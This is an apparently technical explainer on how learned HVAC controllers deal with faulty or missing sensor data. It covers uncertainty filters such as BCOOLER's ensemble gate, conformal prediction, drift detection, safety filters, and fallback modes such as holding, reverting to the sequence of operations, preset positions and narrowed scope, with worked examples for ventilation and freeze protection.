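Suppose that a controller increases ventilation when

estimated carbon dioxide + 2 × its uncertainty > 1,000 parts per million.

When a working sensor reads 850 with an uncertainty of 50, adding twice the uncertainty gives 950, and the controller does nothing. If the sensor fails and a virtual sensor gives 850 with an uncertainty of 100, the total is 1,050 and the controller brings in more air. Without the uncertainty, the controller would treat both cases the same. The uncertainty of a value that the software carries forward should grow every minute.

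A quality flag marks repaired values, which some uses should exclude altogether. A learning controller that trains on repaired values learns partly from its own estimates. Similarly, a fault test cannot use an estimate derived from the return-air sensor to confirm that the sensor is accurate. The controller can also use the flag to decide whether to hold, fall back or narrow its scope when too many of its inputs are estimates.

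Keeping the original record makes it possible to detect missing, stale and wrong sensor data. *Real-world and simulated thermal data from 960 residential multi-zone buildings* (2026) describes a dataset that includes 15 months of measurements from two real houses. The dataset provides the raw and gap-filled versions separately and marks unavailable values as missing.

### The missing radiant temperature

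Walls, windows and ceilings, as well as the air, affect how warm people feel. Mean radiant temperature expresses the effect of those surfaces as a single number. Analysts who haven't measured it often use air temperature instead. The hotel system estimates mean radiant temperature with a linear model that engineers configure for each site.

*When Data Handling Alters Physical Interpretation* (Butler, 2026), an essay on a trade website, argues that how missing data are handled can change what a model appears to show about comfort. It cites a study by Guo and colleagues in the journal *Energy and AI* (2026). By Butler's account, air temperature had about 1.9 times the influence of radiant temperature when the data contained only measured values, and 4.46 times when a machine-learning method called LightGBM handled the missing values.

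Substituting air temperature for the missing values doesn't explain the increase, because the model that produced the 4.46 received them as gaps. LightGBM routes missing values through its decision trees, so it can learn from which records lack a measurement. Butler also criticises the substitution, which probably understates radiant heat because it puts the same number in both columns, but these figures don't measure that effect.

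Butler concludes that no decision should be based on an incomplete record. This rule is too strict for a building that has to heat, cool and ventilate even when some sensors fail. The ratio also describes a model's account of comfort and doesn't show how much worse a controller would perform.

### Experiments with corrupted sensors

Yang, Lin and Zhang, in *Performance of Fully Fault Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Chilled Water Plants*, studied how bias affects a predictive controller designed to adapt to faults. Saad Saoud simulated 20 rooms in which a simple rule, not a learned controller, increased ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million, and compared this rule with an ideal version that always had the true concentration.

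| Study | Fault | Period | Change in energy use | Comfort or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Supply-air sensor 2 °C high | 1 week | +38.7% | Stayed safe |
| Yang and colleagues | Supply-air sensor 4 °C high | 1 week | +73.8% | Stayed safe |
| Yang and colleagues | Supply-air sensor reading low | 1 week | – | Unsafe for all 168 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Chilled-water sensor 4 °C high | 1 week | Up to +16.8% | – |
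| Saad Saoud | Carbon dioxide drift, eight times the normal rate | 30 days | About +0.3% | 0.08 points worse out of 100 |
| Saad Saoud | 20% of carbon dioxide readings missing | 30 days | Under +0.01% | 0.03 points worse out of 100 |

The direction of the supply-air results makes physical sense, because a sensor that reads high makes the plant deliver air that is too cold, which wastes energy, while one that reads low makes the air too warm. The controller's ability to adapt did not help, because it failed to identify the supply-air bias. It did better with the chilled-water sensor, where it mitigated errors when the sensor read low and small errors when it read high. This is a preliminary study of one plant, so the percentages will not carry over to others.

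Saad Saoud's much smaller effects do not show that sensor faults are harmless. His drift varied around zero, so errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, and he expects a persistent bias to do more damage. Readings went missing at random, which made gaps of an hour or more rare. The extra ventilation was also weak. Even with perfect information, carbon dioxide exceeded the threshold 41% of the time, compared with 48% with no control, so a bad decision could not make that figure much worse.

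His results on individual decisions are more useful. With eight times the normal drift, the rule disagreed with the ideal version on 7.0% of decisions, up from 2.6% under normal conditions. Smoothing out noise with the median of the last three readings raised disagreement under normal conditions to 6.3%, because the smoothed value lagged behind the real one. A repair can therefore do more harm than the noise it removes, so engineers should test its effect on the controller's decisions as well as on the signal.

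In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) simulated a way to handle faulty temperature readings. One neural network predicted the indoor temperature from past readings and commands, and another chose whether to pass that prediction or the raw reading to a reinforcement learning controller. The predictor was trained on data from eight days of simple on-off control, with random false temperatures mixed in. Xu and colleagues report significantly fewer temperature violations under several fault patterns, with energy efficiency maintained. Because the predictor still relies on past readings, a sensor that is wrong for weeks could corrupt the prediction as well.

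There is less evidence from real buildings. Ali and colleagues replayed 18 months of hotel data through a forecasting model that learns every five minutes. The software checks for missing and out-of-range readings and limits how much the model can change in each cycle. After three brief temperature spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C, the forecasts settled within five to 45 minutes. But Ali and colleagues acknowledge that a corrupt reading within the allowed range still changes the model once. A sensor that is off by 2 °C for 30 days would supply 8,640 such readings, and their effects can add up even though each change is limited.

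The hotel's learned valve controller has run only in shadow mode, so it has not yet affected a guest's room. Energy data are missing because the meter needs repair, so the controller's live record has no energy result yet.

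## Deciding when not to act

A controller can have accurate readings and still predict badly, for instance on the first hot day after a winter of training data. To withhold action at the right moment, it needs an estimate of how reliable each prediction is and a rule for deciding whether to act on that prediction. BCOOLER, a learned chiller controller from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, had both. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes its trials on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

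### One decision every five minutes

BCOOLER grew out of a controller for Google's own data centres. It works in the supervisory layer. Every five minutes it receives 50 measurements, such as water temperatures, flow rates and equipment status, which the team selected from 176. It then has about a minute to choose an action.

An action has twelve dimensions, which at one site included the temperature setpoints of three chillers, the water flow and pressure, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. Even a coarse grid of four values per adjustable setpoint would give around ten million combinations. The software removes combinations that break fixed rules as it builds the list, leaving at most about 100,000 candidates.

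Fifty-nine constraints, such as a maximum chiller setpoint, apply to the action itself. The software can guarantee that these are met because it chooses the action. Another 24 apply to what the sensors will read afterwards, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. Those readings also depend on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs, so the software can only predict them.

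For each candidate, ten neural networks each predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each constrained sensor will reach. The networks have the same design, but they start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order. Their predictions tend to differ more where there is little training data, so BCOOLER uses the spread as its measure of uncertainty. BCOOLER retrains the networks every day.

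The team used fixed rules instead of the networks for one decision, the number of chillers to run. Chillers should not start or stop more than once every two hours, and a 15-minute forecast cannot show whether one fewer chiller will be enough for that long.

### The filter

For each upper limit on a sensor, a candidate action stays in the running only if

μ + α · σ ≤ u.

Here μ is the average of the ten predictions for that sensor, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the filter is. Luo and colleagues used α = 1. The signs reverse for a lower limit.

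Suppose the water leaving the plant must not exceed 45 °F (about 7 °C). One candidate is predicted at 44.2 ± 0.5, which adds up to 44.7, so it passes. Another, at 44.6 ± 0.9, fails because the total is 45.5, even though its average is below the limit. With α = 2, the first candidate would also fail, at 45.2.

If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an action that only just passed with α = 1 would break the limit about 16% of the time. The real share could be higher, because σ measures only how far the networks disagree and leaves out events that none of them can predict, such as a crowd arriving at the shops. Actions that only just pass are probably common. Warmer chilled water generally takes less energy to make, so the surviving action that uses the least energy will often be close to the temperature limit.

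In 95% of decisions, BCOOLER adds an allowance for uncertainty to the predicted energy use of each action that passed the filter, then picks the action with the lowest total. In the other 5%, or about 14 decisions a day, it explores by subtracting the allowance instead, which favours actions whose energy use is uncertain but might be low. It explores because a learning controller needs some variety in its data, and the old rules had supplied very little. Exploration never brings back an action that the filter has removed, but some of the commands that reached the plant were partly experiments.

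### When no action passes

If the filter removes every candidate, BCOOLER returns control to the sequence of operations. When Luo and colleagues investigated cycles that had produced no action, they found that the cause was often conflicting constraints rather than a lack of knowledge. Facility managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly, and some limits depended on values that the managers chose.

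Suppose one rule requires two pumps in warm weather, another requires at least 600 gallons a minute from each pump, and a third caps the total flow at 1,000. No action can satisfy all three in warm weather. More training data would not fix this, so someone has to change a rule.

A log can distinguish these causes if the software records how many candidates remain after each step. If none pass the fixed rules on actions, the rules conflict. If some pass but none have μ ≤ u, the networks predict that the plant will miss a limit with any of them. The controller has withheld action because of uncertainty only if some candidates have μ ≤ u but none have μ + α · σ ≤ u.

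The constraints could also be too strict even when they left BCOOLER some actions. The team regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the sequence of operations, the older rule-based controller, and several times found that the older controller had taken an action that the constraints barred BCOOLER from. The team worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

People controlled whether BCOOLER could act. The sequence of operations ran each plant by default, and the building automation system accepted BCOOLER's recommendations only after an operator flipped a switch. AI control ended automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. The research team and the system's provider could each end it manually if a recommendation made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to flip the switch again before AI control could resume. The building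 automation system also ran safety checks that could change an action before it reached the equipment.

A missing reading did not necessarily cause a handback, because the software could fill a short gap with an earlier value. The filter's formula does not include the age of a reading, so it treats a filled-in value like a fresh one.

### What the trials measured

Each trial lasted three months, with control alternating daily between BCOOLER and the sequence of operations. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover so that the lingering effects of one controller would not count towards the other's result. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers within each group.

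BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the 9% for the campus and the 13% for the mixed-use building. BCOOLER met its comfort and equipment limits about as often as the old rules did. The baseline was fairly strong because the sequence of operations was tuned before the trials. But the trials ran between seasons, and BCOOLER saved least in warm weather and under heavy load, so the savings over a whole year might be smaller. These savings also can't be ranked against other published figures. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues found claimed savings from reinforcement learning ranging from 5–12% of heating energy to 20–70% of energy cost, all against different baselines.

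The savings are evidence for the whole system but do not show that the uncertainty filter helped. The team would have had to run the system with and without the filter for long enough that both versions ran in similar weather, and the trials were too short.

Some of the same researchers published a simulator for cooling plants in 2022, which would make such comparisons easier. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), an Australian case study by another group, reports that learned control produced 8.81 units of cooling per unit of electricity, against 8.03 for a rule-based baseline. But the learned controller broke the lower limit on chiller load more often than the baseline did, mostly for short periods when the campus needed little cooling.

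### The same controller with and without a gate

In *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, Ding, An and colleagues (2024) made the comparison that was not possible in the BCOOLER trials, but only in simulation. Their controller, CLUE, ran a five-zone, 463-square-metre office under weather from Pittsburgh, Tucson and New York. It uses a Gaussian process instead of several networks. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as conditions move away from its training data. CLUE discards any plan whose first step is too uncertain. If it discards them all, a conventional rule-based controller takes over for that step.

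On one simulated January day, the rule-based controller took over for 26 of 85 steps, or about 30%. Two of those steps came between 16:00 and 21:00, when CLUE without its gate turned the heating off too early and then supplied too little heat to recover. Those two takeovers prevented 135 minutes of discomfort. Some of the other 24 may have given up savings without preventing any discomfort.

Engineers set the gate by choosing the largest prediction error, in degrees, that they will accept. The software then searches past data for the uncertainty level that best separates errors above that limit from those below it. In Pittsburgh, tightening the gate cut comfort violations by roughly 14% and raised energy use by about 1%.

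Ding and colleagues also tested how well different uncertainty measures identify predictions that are wrong by more than 1 °C. An ensemble of five neural networks, similar in principle to BCOOLER's ten, identified between 69% and 83% of these errors in five of the six combinations of city and month, but 16% in Pittsburgh in July. The published figures imply that roughly one in six predictions there had an error of this size that the ensemble missed.

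CLUE's own model caught 99.9% of its large errors in that test. Only 5.6% of its alarms were correct, but large errors were so rare for this model that false alarms were only about 4% of all predictions. In Pittsburgh in January, it missed about a third of its large errors. A gate can therefore work well in one month and poorly in another in the same building.

### When all ten networks are wrong together

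A model is confidently wrong when its prediction has a large error and its reported uncertainty is small. An ensemble is prone to this because its networks learn from the same data and can all make the same mistake.

BCOOLER's early networks had a defect of this type. The sequence of operations had held many settings constant, so the networks could predict energy use with low average error from the measurements alone, and they largely ignored the actions. Ten such networks would presumably also agree with one another, all predicting that a different setpoint would not change energy use.

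The team caught the defect with a test that does not rely on uncertainty. They changed one setting at a time, such as moving a chiller setpoint by half a degree, and compared the predicted change in energy with what engineers expected. They built up a few dozen of these relationships and used a model's combined score across them to decide whether it could go into service. They also gave the networks fewer, better-chosen inputs and stopped training on data from the old rules.

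A sensor mismatch shows how the same problem could arise in a working controller. The 45 °F limit applied to a sensor in the shared pipe that carries water from all the chillers, but each chiller's local control loop used a separate sensor for the water leaving that chiller. In some periods, the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still get a 45 °F reading in the pipe. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements BCOOLER discovered.

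It is an improvement only if the pipe sensor was right, meaning that the chiller's sensor read too high and the water really was at 45 °F. If the pipe sensor read too low, the building was receiving water at 47 °F even though the record showed that the limit had held.

Luo and colleagues do not report what happened to this policy after a recalibration, so the following is an inference. Suppose that the chiller's sensor was the faulty one and a technician corrects it. A chiller setpoint of 46.8 °F now produces water at 46.8 °F. But the networks have learned from months of data with a 2 °F difference, so they might predict 44.8 ± 0.1 °F. The filter adds the uncertainty to the prediction, gets 44.9 °F, and allows the action, even though the water will be 2 °F warmer than predicted.

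Daily retraining would correct this only gradually, because one day adds about 300 examples to a history that grows by thousands each month. The networks might react sooner if their inputs include both temperatures, but their predictions might still not diverge. Withholding action after a recalibration would be more dependable. The technician's work record could trigger a handback until engineers have adjusted the old data by 2 °F and retrained the model. Otherwise, the only protection left is the automatic cut-off, which acts when a limit is broken by more than the tolerance and the water is already too warm.

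### Calibrated prediction intervals

Ensemble disagreement has no fixed relation to how often predictions fail, but conformal prediction gives a margin of error that does. Engineers run the finished model on data not used to train it and sort its errors by size. With 99 errors, the 95th smallest is the margin for a 95% interval. If that error is 0.8 °F, a prediction of 44.4 °F becomes a range of 43.6 to 45.2 °F, so an upper limit of 45 °F rules out the action.

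The method guarantees that the true value will fall inside the range at least 95% of the time, whatever the model. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) states that this guarantee requires the new case and the test cases to be exchangeable, which in effect means they must come from the same conditions. A recalibrated sensor, a heatwave or a new tenant breaks this requirement.

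Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured how much this matters. They trained 12 methods for estimating uncertainty on seven engineering datasets, including the heating loads of simulated buildings, the output of a power plant and the readings of a street-level air sensor. They then tested each method on data similar to the training data, on data skewed towards one end of the range, and on conditions with little or no precedent in the training data, such as the hottest quarter of hours after training on the rest. The table gives the share of true values that fell inside intervals meant to hold 95% of them.

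| Method | Similar conditions | Moderate shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| Basic conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Weighted conformal prediction, where it gave an answer | 96% | 95% | 88% |

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. If too few do, it returns an infinitely wide interval, which is effectively no prediction. Under a severe shift, this happened 85% of the time on average. That may be acceptable for a building with a conventional fallback, but the owner would get little use from the AI they paid for. The finite intervals were not always reliable either. On a dataset of concrete strength, the method produced them only 3% of the time, and they contained just 67% of the true values.

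The ensemble's intervals were too narrow overall, but they were more useful than the basic conformal method's because they still tended to be widest where the ensemble's errors were largest. For a filter like BCOOLER's, this suggests that the ranking of actions by σ may still be reliable in unfamiliar conditions, but that α = 1 is too small. How much larger α should be cannot be determined from data collected in familiar conditions.

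None of these datasets came from a live building controller, so the percentages do not carry over, though the mechanism probably does. A conformal interval takes its margin from past errors, which were small in the recalibration example, so it would have passed the 46.8 °F setpoint just as the ensemble did. Adaptive versions re-estimate the margin as new errors arrive, so they would widen the interval after the first few bad predictions. They limit how long a confident mistake lasts but cannot prevent the first one.

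### Watching for drift

A drift detector checks for signs that the building no longer matches the training data. The simplest version monitors inputs, such as temperatures and occupancy, and raises an alarm when they leave their usual range. This catches a heatwave but misses changes in how the building responds. *Adapting to Change* (2025), a study of building temperature models, distinguishes these two kinds of change. A new heating system may change only the supply temperature, which is an input, whereas better insulation or a change in occupancy alters how the room temperature depends on the inputs.

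A model's prediction intervals can become unreliable even when nearly all the readings for each input stay within their earlier range. Lawal and colleagues trained models on data from the street-level air sensor up to the end of November and tested them on the following winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range. Yet from December to March, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained only 77% to 84% of the true values, compared with at least 93% before.

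Watching the prediction errors works better. If errors normally have a standard deviation of s and average zero, a detector can raise an alarm when the average of the last n errors exceeds 3 · s / √n. To detect a steady offset of d, it needs about

n = (3 · s / d)²

errors. With s at 0.5 °F, a 2 °F offset after a recalibration stands out in the first result. An offset of 0.25 °F takes 36 results, which is three hours at one every five minutes, and longer in practice because neighbouring errors tend to resemble each other. So this gate does catch a confidently wrong model, as long as the sensor it checks against is right. But it needs a few wrong predictions first, which is tolerable for water temperature and too late for anything that can do harm within one cycle.

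A detector that monitors only comfort can miss needless cooling. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a building experiment in which a learned controller cut the average daily temperature violation from 1.04 to 0.07 degree-hours. On 11 February, however, the controller kept cooling a space that was still below its upper temperature limit. Its model was trained on data up to mid-January, when real occupants were heating the room, and conditions had since changed. The room stayed comfortable, so no comfort alarm would have sounded. After the team updated the model, the temperature stayed close to the upper limit and the needless cooling fell.

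*Intelligent Building Automation and Energy Optimization* (February 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes combining all of these checks. It uses the term "competence boundary" for the limit of the conditions in which a model is reliable. The proposed system would monitor inputs, prediction errors and results such as comfort complaints in each zone, after allowing for normal daily and seasonal patterns. When a signal crossed a threshold, the system would switch to a fixed schedule or to predictive control with cautious assumptions.

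The proposal is sensible, but the abstract claims that its cases demonstrate how a fallback "stabilizes performance", when they are illustrative designs with no measurements. Predictive control is also a questionable fallback for a faulty model or sensor, since it needs a model and sensors of its own. The preprint rightly insists that evaluations count false alarms as well as missed ones, because a gate that trips too often loses the savings and gives operators a reason to switch the system off.

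### Filters that change the action

A safety filter does not have to choose between accepting the AI's action and handing back control. It can replace the proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to the predicted limits,

where u_AI is the action that the AI proposed and u the one that goes to the equipment. If the AI asks for a chiller setpoint of 48 °F and the filter calculates that 47 °F is the highest safe value, the chiller gets 47 °F. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores such filters by how often the system breaks its limits and by how far the filter moves the proposed actions. Both scores are necessary, because a filter that always imposed the same cautious setting might never break a limit, but it would leave the AI with nothing to do.

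The filter's main weakness is its own prediction. If its model also contains the 2 °F difference between the sensors, it will still allow 47 °F after recalibration, and the water will be 2 °F too warm. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists filters of this type among the methods that can guarantee hard limits in theory, but notes that the guarantee may fail in a real installation because the model and the real system differ.

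Some filters avoid part of this problem by checking that a safe way out always exists. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested safety filters on a simulated car. One filter used a learned estimate of safety and reduced violations, but had no formal guarantee. Another checked whether the car could still stop, and had a formal guarantee because a stopped car is safe. A building has no equally simple safe state, because conditions in its rooms keep changing after the equipment stops.

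Engineers can also check the controller before it runs. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained a home heating and cooling controller and then calculated that it would stay within its limits, with a margin of 2.003 °C. Such a check has to assume how the building responds to each command, so the three-decimal precision applies only to the calculation. A renovation or a failing heat pump can use up the margin in the real house without changing the calculated figure.

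A learned controller can perform much worse on a real plant than in simulation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that one beat the conventional rules over 90 simulated days, with running costs of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the rules, and a temperature deviation of 0.9 °C, compared with 1.1 °C. In a three-day run on the real plant, it cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3 for the rules, and its temperature deviation was 3.5 °C, compared with 1.1 °C. Three days are too few to judge the cost difference. Although the simulator had been calibrated, any safety check based on it would have had the same errors.

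Limits that use no prediction hold up best against a confidently wrong model. Ali and colleagues' learned valve controller for hotels updates itself every night, but only within fixed limits that its training cannot loosen. The Indiana house had a similar fixed limit, a minimum setpoint of 17 °C. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* overstates this rule's protection by saying it ensured that the house never became dangerously cold. The rule limited only the setpoint, so it could not keep the house warm if the heat pump stopped.

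## Holding, falling back and narrowing scope

A controller that withholds a new command can hold the last command, return control to the sequence of operations, move equipment to a preset position, or give up some decisions and keep the rest.

| Response | Data it still needs | How long it stays acceptable | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | Only what the local control loops measure | Minutes for air quality, often longer for temperature | Conditions change and the command does not |
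| Return to the sequence of operations | Every sensor that the sequence uses | Indefinitely, if those sensors work | The sequence relies on the sensor that failed |
| Preset position | None, or a simple fact such as the season | Until weather or occupancy leaves the range the designer assumed | No single position suits all conditions |
| Narrowed scope | Good readings for the decisions the AI keeps | Hours or days | The AI's remaining decisions work against the rest of the system |

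### A hold is also a decision

Five people are in a 200 m³ room, and the AI has set the outdoor airflow to 50 litres a second. Fifteen more people arrive just as the carbon dioxide sensor drops out, and the AI holds its last command. If the air in the room mixes well, the mass balance for carbon dioxide is

V · dC/dt = G + Q · C_outdoor − Q · C,

where V is the room's volume, C the concentration, Q the airflow and G the amount that the occupants breathe out. Each person emits 0.005 litres a second, so 20 people emit 0.1. The concentration stops rising when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

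C_final = C_outdoor + G / Q = 420 + 2,000 = 2,420 parts per million.

The same formula gives 920 for five people, which is where the room starts. Solving the equation for the time in between gives

C(t) = C_final − (C_final − C_start) · e^(−Qt/V).

V/Q is 4,000 seconds, so after 30 minutes the concentration is 2,420 − 1,500 · e^(−0.45), or about 1,460 parts per million. Holding the airflow at 50 litres a second had the same effect as choosing to supply each person with 2.5 litres a second, a quarter of the earlier rate.

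The equation also gives the longest acceptable hold:

t_max = (V / Q) · ln[(C_final − C_start) / (C_final − C_limit)].

For a limit of 1,000 parts per million, that is 3.7 minutes, less than one five-minute control cycle. If the airflow rises to 200 litres a second after the half-hour hold, the room needs another 32 minutes to get back to 1,000.

Some conventional equipment has a delay that can act as a hold. According to *Safety shutdown*, from a manual by the ventilation manufacturer Maico, the control reacts to a sensor failure only after 10 minutes. The delay avoids false alarms from brief dropouts, but the concentration in the crowded room would reach about 1,130 in that time.

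Holding a damper in position can cause trouble much later. Suppose that on an autumn afternoon the outdoor air is at 10 °C and the air returning from the rooms is at 22 °C. The AI sets the share of outdoor air to 75%, which gives the target supply temperature of 13 °C without using the chiller. It then loses its data and holds the damper there while the outdoor temperature falls by 2 °C an hour.

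| Time | Outdoor air | Mixed air, damper held at 75% outdoor air | Mixed air at 20% outdoor air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | 10 °C | 13.0 °C | 19.6 °C |
| 18:00 | 4 °C | 8.5 °C | 18.4 °C |
| 21:00 | −2 °C | 4.0 °C | 17.2 °C |
| 00:00 | −8 °C | −0.5 °C | 16.0 °C |

At first the local control loop compensates by opening the heating valve. The supply air stays at 13 °C and the operator sees nothing unusual, although the plant is heating outdoor air it doesn't need. If the boiler is off for the season, air below freezing reaches the water-filled coils shortly before midnight. A time limit based on the afternoon's conditions would not have accounted for this, so the limit should reflect how far the weather could change during the hold.

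### Returning to the sequence of operations

The sequence of operations is the usual fallback because the building already has it. *ThermoLLM* (2026), which describes a language-model-based controller, calls rule-based control the most common practical baseline because it is simple, interpretable and easy to run on existing systems. Ding and colleagues chose rule-based control as CLUE's fallback because its actions are conservative and reliable.

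The reliability of a fallback sequence depends on its sensors. According to ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls*, a building automation system can share one sensor value among several control loops. Suppose the AI gives up control because a carbon dioxide sensor has stuck at 600 parts per million. If the fallback sequence sets the damper from the same sensor, it will keep the airflow low however many people arrive.

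The sequence therefore needs, for each important sensor, a version that works without it. A heat-pump manual on ManualsOnline gives an example from conventional automation. If the outdoor coil's temperature sensor fails, the unit defrosts at fixed intervals during heating and stops each defrost after five minutes, so it sometimes defrosts when there is no ice. The equivalent in the meeting room is to ventilate for 20 people during booked hours.

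Engineers can check for shared sensors by listing the inputs to the AI and each fallback, then disconnecting those inputs one at a time during commissioning. They should also test false but plausible values, because software can detect a disconnected sensor more easily than a stuck one.

### Moving equipment to a preset position

A preset position needs no live reading, so it can still work if every sensor fails. But the designer has to weigh the risk of wasting heat against the risk of poor air. If the meeting room's preset is 200 litres a second, the air stays acceptable for 20 people. With only five people in the room and 0 °C outside, heating the extra 150 litres a second to 22 °C takes about 4 kW. A preset of 50 litres a second saves that heat, but carbon dioxide returns to 2,420 parts per million when the room is full.

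Closing the outdoor air damper protects coils in freezing weather. AARST's *RMS-LB 2018 with 12/20 Revisions* (2018), a radon standard for large buildings, notes that some dampers close fully or to a minimum position when the outdoor temperature falls below about 35–42 °F (2–6 °C), often to protect water coils. Engineered Systems' *Protect your cooling coils* (2001) describes closure as a popular method before ASHRAE raised its ventilation requirements, after which closing the damper in an occupied building could trigger an alert about inadequate ventilation. Rooms that rely on air pressure for protection need their own preset states, because stopping a fan there can expose people.

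A preset that suits one operating mode can also be wrong in another. ASHRAE (2024) corrected a conventional sequence that set the maximum opening of the return-air damper to zero whenever the air handler was outside occupied mode, so the unit ran on 100% outdoor air while warming the building before people arrived. Heating outdoor air from 0 °C to 30 °C takes two and a half times as much heat as heating recirculated room air from 18 °C to 30 °C.

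### Narrowing the AI's scope

If only one input has failed, the AI can often keep making the decisions that do not depend on it. For example, when the meeting room's carbon dioxide sensor fails, the sequence can set a fixed airflow while the AI continues to choose the supply-air temperature.

Conventional equipment also narrows its scope. According to ManualsLib's *OAT Temperature Sensor Problem*, one unit keeps running after its outdoor temperature sensor fails, but locks out the economizer and compressor heating and cooling. It also stops adjusting its heating and cooling setpoints to the outdoor temperature. The fans can still move air, but the rooms may get neither heating nor cooling, so telling the operator only that the unit is still running would be misleading.

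Decisions that the AI gives up can still affect the ones it keeps. Suppose the AI raises the supply-air temperature from 13 to 15 °C to save chiller energy, while local control loops adjust airflow to keep the rooms at 24 °C. The supply air is now 9 °C cooler than the rooms instead of 11 °C, so the rooms need 22% more of it. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of airflow, so it could increase by about 80%. An AI that no longer controls or measures the fans might record the chiller's energy saving but not the extra fan energy.

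Tighter limits can also narrow the AI's scope, for example by allowing it to move a setpoint by at most 1 °C. That limit has to be measured from a fixed value or from the control sequence's setpoint. If it applies only to each change, an AI that acts every five minutes can still move the setpoint by 12 °C in an hour.

### What Guideline 36 prescribes

ASHRAE's Guideline 36 is a voluntary collection of standard sequences for conventional control. Its freeze protection both narrows scope and uses preset positions. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Buildings.Controls.OBC.ASHRAE.G36.AHUs.MultiZone.VAV.SetPoints*, a software version of the guideline's air-handler sequences, sets out three stages of this protection from the May 2020 text.

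| Stage | Trigger | Response | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply air below 4.4 °C for 5 minutes | Outdoor damper moves to its minimum; heating coil keeps supply air at 6 °C or above | Supply air above 7 °C for 5 minutes |
| 2 | Supply air below 3.3 °C for 5 minutes | Outdoor dampers close for 1 hour; an alarm reports the loss of ventilation | Minimum ventilation resumes after the hour, in stage 1 |
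| 3 | Freeze thermostat trips, or supply air stays below 3.3 °C for 15 minutes or below 1 °C for 5 minutes | Fans stop, outdoor damper closes, heating runs, and water circulates through the cooling coil | A person resets it |

Stage 1 would move the damper stuck at 75%, because it overrides the position regardless of the AI's last command. Stage 2 gives up ventilation for an hour. If the air handler served only the crowded meeting room, carbon dioxide would rise by 30 parts per million each minute, from 920 to 2,720 over that hour. In stage 3, circulation helps because moving water is less likely to freeze.

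Some stages do not protect against a failed sensor. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's version, the freeze-protection block receives the supply-air temperature but no signal showing whether the sensor is working. If the sensor fails and reads −40 °C, the unit shuts down after five minutes and stays off until an operator resets it. A sensor stuck at 20 °C is more dangerous because the local control loop closes the heating valve when the air seems too warm, and the freeze protection does not respond because it uses the same reading.

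Only a separate freeze thermostat can catch that failure, and by default the software is set up for a unit without one. *Heating and Cooling Coil Freeze Protection Design for 100% Outside Air AHUs* (2023), from the US National Institutes of Health, describes thermostats typically set to trip at 37 °F (about 3 °C). It calls for several across the coil, because each responds only to the area near the lower ends of its sensing tube.

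The freeze thermostat's wiring also handles one kind of lost communication, a broken wire. The thermostat's contact is normally closed and opens when it detects freezing air, so a broken wire gives the same signal as a trip. A break may shut the unit down unnecessarily, but it will not leave the unit running without freeze protection.

Under a revision by ASHRAE (2024), each zone, meaning a room or group of rooms with its own thermostat, sends requests to start or continue operating modes such as overnight heating. This reduces network traffic because the central controller no longer has to poll every zone. But a zone that loses its connection cannot send a new request, and the central controller could treat the lack of requests as a sign that the zone is comfortable unless it also checks the connection.

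The guideline provides an alarm for a badly calibrated airflow sensor. ASHRAE (2020) extended the alarm's delay from 10 to 30 minutes and set a minimum discrepancy for triggering it. These changes should reduce false alarms, but an AI that waits for the alarm before withholding action could use a bad airflow reading for half an hour.

### Moving between modes

The four responses can be combined into a set of modes:

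normal ⇄ narrowed ⇄ fallback ← manual

An override switches the system from any mode to manual, and a serious failure switches it directly from normal to fallback. The following illustrative values suit the air handler in the examples, controlled by an AI that acts every five minutes.

| Mode | Who or what is in control | Enter when | Time limit | Return when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | AI, within its usual limits | Conditions for return from narrowed mode hold | None | – |
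| Narrowed | AI sets supply-air temperature; airflow uses the full-room preset | Carbon dioxide reading is over 3 minutes old or fails a test | 24 hours, then fallback | All readings pass for 30 minutes; go to normal |
| Fallback | Sequence of operations, without the suspect sensors | AI command is over 1 minute late, a second key sensor fails, or a measured limit is broken | None, but alert staff after 1 hour | All readings pass and the AI predicts accurately for 2 hours; go to narrowed |
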